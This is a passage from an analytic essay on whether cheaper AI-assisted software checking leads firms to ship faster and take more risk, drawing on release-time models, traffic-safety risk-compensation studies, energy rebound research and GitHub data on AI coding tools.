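Real checking tools probably increase both b and S. Tests that find the obscure faults in a planned release look like an increase in b. An off-switch that lets engineers undo any change within a minute is more like an increase in S, because it is most useful to a team that wants to try something risky.

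### How far checking holds the firm back

Trammell also considers a ceiling on C, beyond which extra boldness brings no benefit. In his example, if aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements therefore probably raised the number of crashes. But an airline today gains very little by flying recklessly, so further improvements mostly make flying safer.

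The table shows the k = 1 case without a ceiling and with a ceiling of 3.

| Safety work S | C, no ceiling | Survival | C, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the ceiling on speed, survival falls as checking gets cheaper until the firm reaches full speed, and then rises. From that point the offset is zero, because the firm cannot go any faster.

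A software firm is at its ceiling if it already ships code as soon as it is written, or if its customers won't accept more change. A firm whose finished work waits two weeks for sign-off is well below it. Cheap AI coding tends to push firms into the second group. Bhati compares buying AI licences without adding checking capacity to installing more machines at the start of a factory line without expanding inspection. Demirer and colleagues found that commits grew far more than releases, which suggests a long queue of unreleased work, though not all of it is waiting for checks.

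Making code cheaper to write also raises the ceiling, because more code is then worth shipping. In the table, a firm with S at 8 survives 69% of the time when the ceiling is 3, but only 42% of the time when the ceiling is 7 and checking stays the same.

### What delay costs

Testers' wages are often the smaller part of c3. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), from Bell Labs, counted a lost economic initiative among the costs of continued testing. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) say that a firm releasing early gains more time on the market before its product is out of date, free testing by customers, and sometimes the advantage of being first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. Early release also has drawbacks in their model,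 since a buggy product spreads more slowly and annoying users loses the firm goodwill. Even with more reports from users, the firm sometimes does better to wait.

Delay should cost a firm more as AI spreads, because rivals can replace its software sooner. If a version earns money for 100 days before a rival's better one replaces it, each day of delay loses 1% of its earning life. If rivals need only 50 days, each day loses 2%. The cost of delay then doubles, as in the third row of the first table, even if the firm itself changes nothing.

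Rivalry may also change behaviour in ways that a fixed c3 doesn't capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is very different from a firm's product decisions, but most people who have worked on a late project will recognise the pattern.

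Better safety might even keep a race going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This is risk compensation by an industry, and it doesn't require any single firm to be careless. The model concerns disasters that would hit both firms, so it applies only loosely to ordinary software, where one firm's outage often benefits its rivals.

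### Who pays for failure

The firm in the release-time model counts only its own costs. Suppose each escaped fault costs the firm an extra $5,000 and costs its users $20,000. With the old tools, the firm releases the software on day 32 with 20 faults remaining. If it had to pay the full $25,000 per fault, it would test until day 64 and leave 4 faults. Liability law is one way to make the firm bear its users' costs.

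This doesn't mean firms always ship too early, because users also lose something by waiting. If each day's delay also cost users $20,000, counting everyone's costs would multiply both c3 and c2 − c1 by five, and the best release would again be on day 32 with 20 faults. In the journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Under competition in the 2003 version, the firm whose product offers customers more value enters earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patching.

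When a firm bears only part of the cost of a failure, the danger is greater if failures are large. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" for AI systems, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A modest improvement in checking can therefore do harm, even where a large one would help. Suppose a release would earn the firm $10 million, and a failure would do $100 million of damage, of which the firm would bear $20 million. The firm will release the product if the chance of failure is below 50%, but the release benefits society only if the chance is below 10%. If better checking cuts the chance from 60% to 30%, the firm releases a product it would otherwise have held back, at an expected net loss to society of $20 million. If checking cuts the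 chance to 5%, the release has an expected net benefit of $5 million.

A vendor that bears more of the cost of its defects won't necessarily ship fewer of them, though. A company that runs its software in the cloud bears a larger share of that cost than one that sells programs for customers to run themselves. Yet in the model in *Patching the Cloud*, the cloud vendor does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them. One plausible reason is that the vendor can repair a single copy for everybody, which lowers the total cost of a defect even though the vendor bears more of it.

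Customers can also give a vendor a reason to invest in reliability by paying more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among the businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. This works for ordinary software only if buyers can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one before they buy.

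### If the firm overrates its checks

Both models assume that the firm knows how good its checking is. If it buys AI testing tools and believes that b has doubled to 0.10 when it is still 0.05, it will release on day 23, expecting 10 faults to escape. About 32 will escape, compared with 20 before it bought the tools.

Trammell's model gives a similar result. With k at 1, a firm that believes S has risen from 2 to 4 will choose C = 3. If S is still 2, the firm's chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. This mistake can backfire even where a real improvement in S would have helped. A firm could easily make it by relying on a hundred passing tests that assert very little, or on a second AI reviewer that misses the same faults as the first.

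### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that this reasoning would also count against most past safety work. The people who put seat belts in cars probably spent little time on risk compensation, yet cars became safer, and many studies have found that drivers compensate little. If safety improvements usually backfired, engineering would have a much worse safety record.

The ceiling on C resolves much of this objection. A driver wearing a seat belt can't gain much by driving recklessly, so most of the safety benefit remains. The objection does refute the claim that safety work always backfires, but Trammell's model doesn't imply that. Extra risk-taking cancels or outweighs the safety benefit only when a firm has something to lose, could still gain a lot by going faster, and uses checks that work mainly by making bold moves safer.

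Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend a much stronger version in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, they argue that if AI is certain to fail at some point, and does more damage the more powerful it is, then safety measures that postpone the failure make it worse. They say the argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or using aircraft maintenance checklists, because these measures don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time. In a footnote they allow that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this.

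Most software failures are survivable, and engineers learn from them, so postponing one doesn't usually make it worse. But better checks do let a firm attempt larger changes.

A firm can roughly predict how better automated checks would affect it by asking what it would do if its current ones disappeared. If it would keep shipping at the same rate, the checks aren't limiting its speed, and improving them should mostly reduce failures. If it would ship much more slowly, as I suspect many large online services would, better checks will probably speed it up.

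Either response takes time, because managers have to notice that releases have become safer before they shorten the schedule. Failures may therefore fall in the first months after a firm improves its checks and then rise again, so an early measurement will tend to understate the offset.

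## Did drivers use up the safety of safer cars?

Cars are the best-studied case of the behaviour these models predict. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) traces the idea to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before.

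### The argument over Peltzman

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without these rules. Using accident data for 1947 to 1972, he related deaths before the rules to drinking, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a long-run trend. He then projected that relationship forward, and the actual death rate was no lower than the projection. The result he was surest of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

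Peltzman's explanation was that people took more risks in safer cars. Occupants were less likely to die in a given crash, but there were more crashes, and more pedestrians and cyclists died. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published later in 1975, he more cautiously called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The finding depends entirely on the projected line. If 90 people died in a year when the projection was 90, the rules look useless. But if 100 would have died without them, the rules saved ten lives and the projection was only a tenth too low. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction, with some variables chosen arbitrarily and some important ones missing. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected the assumptions,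 model and data, and cited other data in which the safety standards did reduce deaths.

Crandall and Graham (1984) re-estimated the effect in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extending the series to 1981 and allowing for car weight, the share of truck traffic and the kinds of road people drove on. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

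Peltzman has since said he would ask an undergraduate who handed in his 1975 study to redo it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls it "a primitive piece of work", but says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That seems a fair description of the literature.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are easier to study than rules for car makers because they start on a known date. Britain's took effect on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin's 1986 study, as summarised by Vrolix, found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers than expected without the law, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes, since a single law change in one country is hard to separate from whatever else happened that year.

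The United States offers a better test because almost every state passed a seat belt law between 1984 and the mid-1990s, at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They separated deaths of people inside cars from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's seat belt cannot protect. If belted drivers become careless, deaths in the second group should rise.

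Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt laws raised belt use by 1%, deaths inside cars fell by about 0.13%, with no detectable effect on anyone else. They compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Simply comparing states with one another is misleading. States where more people wore belts had more deaths both inside and outside cars, probably because people buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav think this explains why several earlier studies, including some by Garbacz, had found that riskier driving offset at least some of the benefit of belts.

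A finding of "no detectable effect" doesn't rule out a small one. In the data, only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, against 35,000 inside, so the estimate is noisy. At the top of its margin of error, a rise in belt use that saved 47 car occupants would have killed about ten people outside cars. The data are therefore consistent with added deaths outside cars offsetting about a fifth of the lives saved, but not all of them.

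Cohen and Einav also report a gap that looks like an offset but probably isn't one. The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. By the offset formula, that difference would be an offset of 46% to 73%. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the government's method, which produced too high a forecast because it relied on estimates of belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. Comparing a software vendor's promised reduction in bugs with the reduction a customer gets is likely to run into the same problem.

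In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states strengthened their laws. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which allow a fine only if police have stopped the driver for something else, had a smaller effect. Most of their estimates again show no effect on people outside cars, but when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker law to the stronger one. Cohen and Einav also had an odd result in this direction, which they could not explain.

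The safety gain from seat belt laws does not appear to have faded as people adjusted. In one version of the analysis, deaths in cars fell by about 5% in the year a strong seat belt law took effect and were down by almost 9% four or more years later. More than three decades of data show no return to the old level. Drivers can adjust quickly when they feel a change, however. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal. Deaths took about two years to return to their old level.

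### Racing drivers and taxi drivers

Some drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks. Formula One cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, but *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the changes had no effect, on average, on the number of driver casualties.

The NASCAR evidence that drivers use up the safety of safer cars is weaker than its reputation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied the American stock-car series because its cars are similar, its drivers are all very good, and they stay buckled, which removes much of what complicates ordinary road data. Using races from 1972 to 1993, they found that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, and each crash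 is 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by about 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra recklessness offsets about 18% of the safety gain. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) is right about wrecked cars, which became more common, but wrong about injured drivers.

The most careful trial took place in Munich in the early 1980s. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. They wanted to test the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people always drift back to the level of risk they are willing to accept, and so eventually cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure. A separate forecast was that fitting the brakes to every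 German car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

The taxis with the new brakes crashed about as often as the others. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked hard more often. A study of taxis in Oslo also found that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, at 2.2 seconds compared with 2.8 for drivers without them.

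Ordinary drivers did not drive differently with anti-lock brakes in a US government study. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with the anti-lock brakes working and one without. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance, acceleration, steering or overtaking. The study covered normal driving, so it provides little evidence about emergencies. Many Americans may not have known enough about the brakes to take advantage of them. In a 1998 telephone survey for the same research programme, many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them.

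Like the Munich taxi drivers, the racers drive for a living and benefit from arriving sooner. Both groups are experts who can take a car closer to its limit, know roughly where that limit is, and know exactly what equipment they have. Racers also compete against rivals in equally safe cars, so a driver who uses none of the added safety to drive harder may lose places to one who does. Formula One and NASCAR drivers have all of this in common, yet one group appears to have used up about five times as much safety as the other, so you can't tell how large the offset will be just from knowing that drivers are expert and competitive.

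### Putting a number on the response

The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans proposed a simple measure in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Engineers predict how much a measure will improve safety if everyone behaves as before. The actual improvement is then

actual change = (1 + *f*) × predicted change

where *f* is the feedback from people's behaviour. If *f* is 0, nobody reacts. If it is −1, the measure achieves nothing, and below −1 it does harm. The offset used in the earlier sections is simply −*f*. Evans disliked terms such as "risk compensation" because they assume an explanation, and because people sometimes react by becoming more careful, which makes *f* positive.

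He put *f* for compulsory seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2. On that estimate drivers lose at most a tenth of the benefit, and they may gain a little, perhaps because buckling up reminds them that they could crash. Here are his cases alongside the racing results:

| Safeguard | What researchers counted | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Deaths | −20% to 10% |
| Safer NASCAR cars | Driver injuries | About 18% |
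| Faster acceleration | Time to spare when crossing traffic | 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Crashes | About 100% |
| Safer Formula One cars | Driver casualties | About 100% |
| Painted crosswalks | Pedestrians hit, per person crossing | Over 100% |

The acceleration figure comes from an experiment in which drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment to cross in front of an approaching car. A car that accelerated faster gave them an extra half-second of safety, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps. The Munich row would show a better result if it measured harm, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented.

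The crosswalk study compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. The painted ones were busier, but even after allowing for that, the people using them were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers any more careful, though the painted crossings may also have been on more dangerous roads. A firm that overrates the AI testing tools it buys makes the same mistake as those pedestrians.

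### Would a software firm react like a racer or a commuter?

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund reviewed the debate for injury-prevention professionals. He proposed four questions to ask about a safety measure, which Vrolix lists with a rule of thumb for each. People are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the measure, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no reason to act differently, or if somebody tightly controls their behaviour.

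Developers notice most checks. A test suite reports success or failure on every change, usually within minutes, so developers learn what it can catch, much as drivers learn how well their brakes work. Other checks are more like the steel beams inside car doors, which Evans cites as a safeguard that hardly anyone reacts to because hardly anyone knows it is there. Meta's overnight system contacts an engineer only when it finds a possible bug. Most engineers whose changes it examines will never get a message from it, so they should find it hard to rely on.

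Whether a check affects people depends on what it replaces. If a firm replaces a two-week wait for sign-off with one night of tests, every team's plans change. Adding one more scan to a process that already runs overnight changes nobody's day. Fear also matters, since an engineer who is no longer woken at 3 a.m. by bad releases will probably approve the next one more readily.

Software firms differ from commuters most in their motive to go faster. Someone who drives 10% faster on a 20-minute trip saves less than two minutes. A software firm that ships a month sooner may win a customer that would have gone elsewhere, and some managers ask for speed outright, like the technology chief who told his engineers to double their output. A firm has little reason to speed up work on a payroll program that already does what its users want, so better tests there would do little to speed up releases.

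The last condition is freedom, and a firm has more of it than a racing driver. NASCAR decides what a car must look like and when the race starts, while most firms set their own release schedules and decide how large each change may be. Individual developers have less freedom, because their managers can keep the schedule fixed when the tests improve. Firms also have limited room to speed up releases of a product if its customers must approve every new version.

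A large online service competing for customers therefore meets all four conditions, so the Munich taxis are a better guide to it than the seat-belt laws. The maker of a stable product that changes twice a year fails at least two of the conditions.

The traffic literature also suggests that firms will react more strongly to some kinds of check than to others. Elvik, as summarised by Vrolix, argues that drivers respond more to measures that prevent crashes than to measures that soften them, partly because a driver notices better brakes at every stop but an airbag only in a crash. On this view, firms would offset more of the gain from testing, which prevents failures, than of the gain from staged release, which limits the damage. The evidence is mixed, though. The Formula One study found a larger response when it looked only at the chance of dying in a crash. Engineers also use damage-limiting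 measures far more often than drivers use airbags, since a busy team may reverse a bad release every week.

### The driver is in the car

A driver who takes more risks because he is wearing a seat belt could be injured himself. This probably does a lot to keep the offset small on ordinary roads, and it is the main reason to be careful about applying these studies to firms, whose failures can hurt others. When Cloudflare went down, other companies' websites went down too, and those companies lost orders, not Cloudflare's engineers.

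The comparison between pedestrians and software users is also imperfect. Traynor, in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, describes the usual argument that when a safeguard reduces a user's loss in an accident, the user takes less care and other people suffer for it. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they are worse off if drivers take less care. A software test protects both the firm and its users from the faults it catches, so users end up worse off only if the firm, by shipping faster or taking more risks, causes more new failures than the test prevents.

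Users are in the same position as pedestrians when a safeguard protects only the firm. Examples are a contract that limits what the firm owes for an outage and an insurance policy that covers the firm's losses. Insurers call the resulting carelessness moral hazard.

Firms bear less of the harm from their failures than drivers do, so they will tolerate more failures, but they won't necessarily compensate more for better checks. A firm that hardly suffers when its software breaks was not holding back out of fear, so better checks won't make it ship much faster. It is more likely to use up the gain by cutting its testing budget, whereas a driver can't cut back on a compulsory seat belt. The extra speed should come mostly from firms that failure hurts badly, as in Trammell's model.

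## How much of an efficiency gain is usually lost to extra use?

Energy economists have argued about the same problem since 1865, and they have better data than traffic researchers because fuel use is easier to measure than reckless driving. The rebound effect is their term for the part of an expected saving that is lost because people use the cheaper service more. It is the same as the offset described in earlier sections, but applied to fuel savings instead of reductions in failures.

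The argument that efficiency gains can be lost to extra use began with coal. The economist William Stanley Jevons thought better steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because efficient engines make power cheap and people find new uses for cheap power. Some Victorians hoped that consumption would stand still or fall even as engines did more work, but Jevons wrote that "the very contrary is the truth," in a passage quoted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*. In *The Coal Question*, he estimated that the population had about doubled since 1800 while coal consumption had grown at least eightfold, so each person used four times as much. He expected engines to become two or three times as efficient within a century, and thought this would only make industry more dependent on coal.

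"Jevons paradox" has since become a slogan for the idea that efficiency raises total consumption, an effect called backfire. Jevons's figures can't support a general rule. Coal use grew as engines improved, but trade and railways were growing too, and nobody can observe how much coal Victorian Britain would have used if its engines had stopped improving. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) makes the same objection to modern studies that find backfire in long historical series.

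### A worked case

Suppose someone drives 10,000 miles a year in a car that gets 25 miles to the gallon, burning 400 gallons. A car that is 1% more efficient would save about 4 gallons if the driver covered the same distance. But each mile would also cost about 1% less, which encourages more driving. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. If it is −0.5, the driver goes 0.5% farther, or 50 extra miles, which burn 2 gallons. The driver saves 2 gallons instead of 4, so the rebound, the share of the saving lost to extra use, is 50%.

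This is why economists can use the elasticity to measure the direct rebound, which is the extra use of the cheaper service itself. At an elasticity of −1, the extra driving uses up all the fuel saved. Beyond −1, when a 1% fall in price leads to more than 1% extra use, fuel consumption rises, which economists call backfire.

The match is exact only for small changes. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k* and the elasticity has a constant size *η*, then

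rebound = (*k*^*η* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

If a car's fuel economy doubles and *η* is 0.5, the rebound is 41% instead of 50%. The threshold for backfire stays at *η* = 1 however large the improvement.

The shortcut also assumes that drivers respond the same way to a cheaper mile whether it comes from a better engine or cheaper petrol. Gillingham and colleagues report mixed evidence. In some studies, drivers seem to respond less to efficiency than to petrol prices, perhaps because they see the pump price at every visit. Other studies found an equal or larger response to efficiency.

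### How large the rebound usually is

Gillingham and colleagues selected the better recent studies of driving and household electricity, which give elasticities between about −0.05 and −0.4. This means that 5% to 40% of the efficiency gain is lost to extra use (the direct rebound), with most studies between 5% and 25%. The researchers chose studies that follow the same places or people over time or use something close to an experiment, because comparing different households tends to exaggerate the response.

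People also spend the money they save. The UK Energy Research Centre's *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives the example of a family that insulates its loft and puts the saving towards a holiday abroad. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that including such effects brings the rebound among consumers to between 20% and 40%.

Savings in one place can also increase use elsewhere. If Americans burn less oil, the world price falls and other people buy more. This effect alone cannot cancel the whole saving, because the price stays down only if total demand has fallen. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that it offsets 20% to 30% of the saving for oil, and they do not expect the total rebound, from all causes, to exceed 60% in most cases.

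Other reviews give higher estimates. Steve Sorrell's *The Rebound Effect* (2007), a review of the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre, tentatively put the economy-wide rebound somewhat below 100%, according to Carbon Commentary's *The rebound effect* (2007). *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, 21 of which used computer models of whole economies. Most estimated a rebound of 50% or more.

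The disagreement is mostly about whether to trust the models. Models that assume firms can substitute freely between energy, labour and machinery produce backfire almost automatically, while models that assume fixed proportions produce no rebound. Gillingham and colleagues note that simulations of the British economy have ranged from a negative rebound to a massive backfire. Brockway and colleagues give more weight to how often such varied methods find a rebound of more than half the expected savings. Even on their reading, most efficiency gains still save some energy.

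Backfire is rare partly because the cost of fuel is only one limit on how much people use something. A more efficient car, for example, doesn't make the journey shorter. In a field trial that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households that received efficient clothes washers washed only slightly more (an elasticity of −0.06), since cheaper washing doesn't create more dirty laundry. Jevons's steam engines were different because fuel was a large part of the cost of steam power, and there was an enormous amount of work that steam power wasn't yet used for.

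A programme in Mexico subsidised replacements for old refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7% in homes that replaced a refrigerator, and rose in those that replaced an air conditioner. This may not be a true case of backfire, because the households had also received money and their new appliances may well have been bigger or quieter as well as more efficient. Similarly, a firm that buys an AI subscription usually gets more than cheaper checking, since the tool that checks its code also writes it.

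### The full price of a change

In software, extra use means making more changes, and failures are equivalent to the fuel consumed. The elasticity rule needs one adjustment here, because a team deciding whether to make a change considers all the time and money it will take to write it, check it and clean up if it fails. Better checking reduces only the last two.

Suppose the team from the first section, which makes 100 changes a month and has 10 failures, spends $1,000 to write each change and $500 to check it. Each failure costs $5,000, which adds $500 to the average cost of a change. If AI halves both the cost of checking and the failure rate, the full cost of a change falls from $2,000 to $1,500. If the elasticity is −1, the team then makes 133 changes a month and has 6.7 failures.

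If AI has already cut the cost of writing a change to $50, the same improvement in checking cuts the full cost from $1,050 to $550, almost in half.

| | Writing costs $1,000 | Writing costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the full cost of a change | 25% | 48% |
| Changes a month, from 100 | 133 | 191 |
| Failures a month, from 10 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Offset | 33% | 91% |
| Elasticity above which checking backfires | −2.4 | −1.07 |

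When code was expensive, better checking could backfire only if a team's demand for changes was extraordinarily sensitive to their cost. With cheap code, the threshold is close to the ordinary one for fuel. The dollar figures are invented, and the elasticity for software can't be taken from the energy studies and surely differs between a start-up and a payroll department. But whatever the exact numbers, as code gets cheaper to write, checks and failures make up a larger share of the cost of a change, so making them cheaper causes a larger rebound.

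### Where saved hours go

AI also saves labour. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. When chatbot users were asked what they did with the time they saved, about 85% said they moved it to other job tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People could evidently give more than one answer.

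These are shares of people, so they don't measure how much time went to each activity. Official records do show that people hardly worked less. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on hours or earnings larger than 2%, even among people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut jobs or wage bills compared with other workplaces.

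So the saved hours stayed at work. Their effect on reliability depends on whether people used them to work more carefully or to produce more. A minority of users said that AI had created new tasks for them, about 8% where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots and about 17% where it did. Of those new tasks, 35% were quality review or ethics and compliance. Examples in Fortune (2025) include people editing text that AI had written and Humlum redesigning exams so that students couldn't cheat with AI. AI created the need for this kind of checking, which would not make people's older work more reliable.

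The survey also predates the coding agents that now write whole changes. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, where the technology chief had asked engineers to double their output, the gain clearly went into volume. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Mert Demirer, one of the economists who studied developers on GitHub, instead advises firms to make teams smaller and move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software. Following this advice could improve checking or only speed up releases.

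### How much code gets through

Demirer and colleagues give the best evidence on what happens when one step of software development becomes much cheaper and the others don't. They measured GitHub developers' output at six steps, from lines of code to releases.

The researchers used a matched event study because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would have made a plain before-and-after comparison misleading. They paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted the tool but had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI in private. They then compared each person's weekly output with that person's own average in the 11 weeks before adoption, and followed the pairs for 30 weeks.

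They also ran the method on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way everywhere, had a lasting effect of 23%. The effect of coding agents that work alongside the developer settled at 109%, so busy spells explain at most a small part of the gain.

The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting. The last column adds the effect of agents that work on their own.

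| Step | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | All AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The release figure is the least reliable in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and among the individual agents, only Claude Code showed a clear rise (29%). The rise was about 1% for GitHub's own agent and about 0% for OpenAI's Codex.

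### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model. Each step combines the output of the previous step with the effort people put into reviewing, coordinating and deciding. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If *σ* is very large, a team short of reviewers can make up for the shortage with more code. If it is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra code is useless without extra review.

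If the output of the previous step grows by a factor *A* and effort at this step grows by a factor *B*, then output at this step grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)*B*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how heavily the step depends on the one before. Demirer and colleagues hold effort fixed, so *B* is 1. They fitted the model to the autocomplete column, because autocomplete helps only with typing code, and got *σ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.75. With those values *ρ* is −3, and the formula becomes

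(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25/*B*³)^(−1/3)

If AI triples the code and nobody does more of anything else, the output of the next step grows by 53%. Infinite code would raise it by only 59%. After all five later steps, either amount gives about 9% more releases. On this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

Checking has its effect through *B*. Suppose AI doubles the amount a team can check and halves the share of changes that fail, from 10% to 5%. The result depends on how much code was already arriving. In each row below, the team starts at 100 changes and 10 failures a month.

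| Code arriving, compared with a team in balance | Changes after checking doubles | Failures | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 109 | 5.4 | 9% |
| Twice as much | 140 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Ten times as much | 199 | 9.9 | 99% |

The team in balance keeps almost all of the safety gain because it has little extra code to ship. The team with ten times as much code was already shipping as fast as it could check, so it doubles its output and has as many failures as before. So if checking is holding back a large stock of written code, cheaper checking should release much of it, and the rebound will be large.

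The effort in Demirer and colleagues' model covers more than checking. It also includes deciding whether a feature is worth having, which an AI reviewer that finds bugs doesn't settle. The model's two parameters come from a fit to five points, and Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised.

Not all the unreleased code is waiting to be released. AI tends to write wordy code, and some of it is experiments that nobody meant to ship. Pull requests grew far more than releases, which could mean that a queue is building up or that each release now contains more changes. In the second case, users are already receiving much more new code than the 30% rise in releases suggests, and that extra code is part of the rebound.

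Agents that work on their own can open pull requests, a later step than committing code, and they raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Opening a pull request is easier than checking one, but the result suggests that easing a late step lets more work through, as the weak-link account predicts. Whether that is encouraging depends on whether one wants cheaper checking to make software more reliable or faster to ship.

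Demirer and colleagues infer quality only from ratings and downloads, without measuring reliability directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Their results make a large rebound in releases a reasonable forecast. Whether failures would also rise depends on how often the extra releases fail, which their data don't record.

Users may be the next weak link, since the growth in new apps has brought no growth in total use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no attention left for them.

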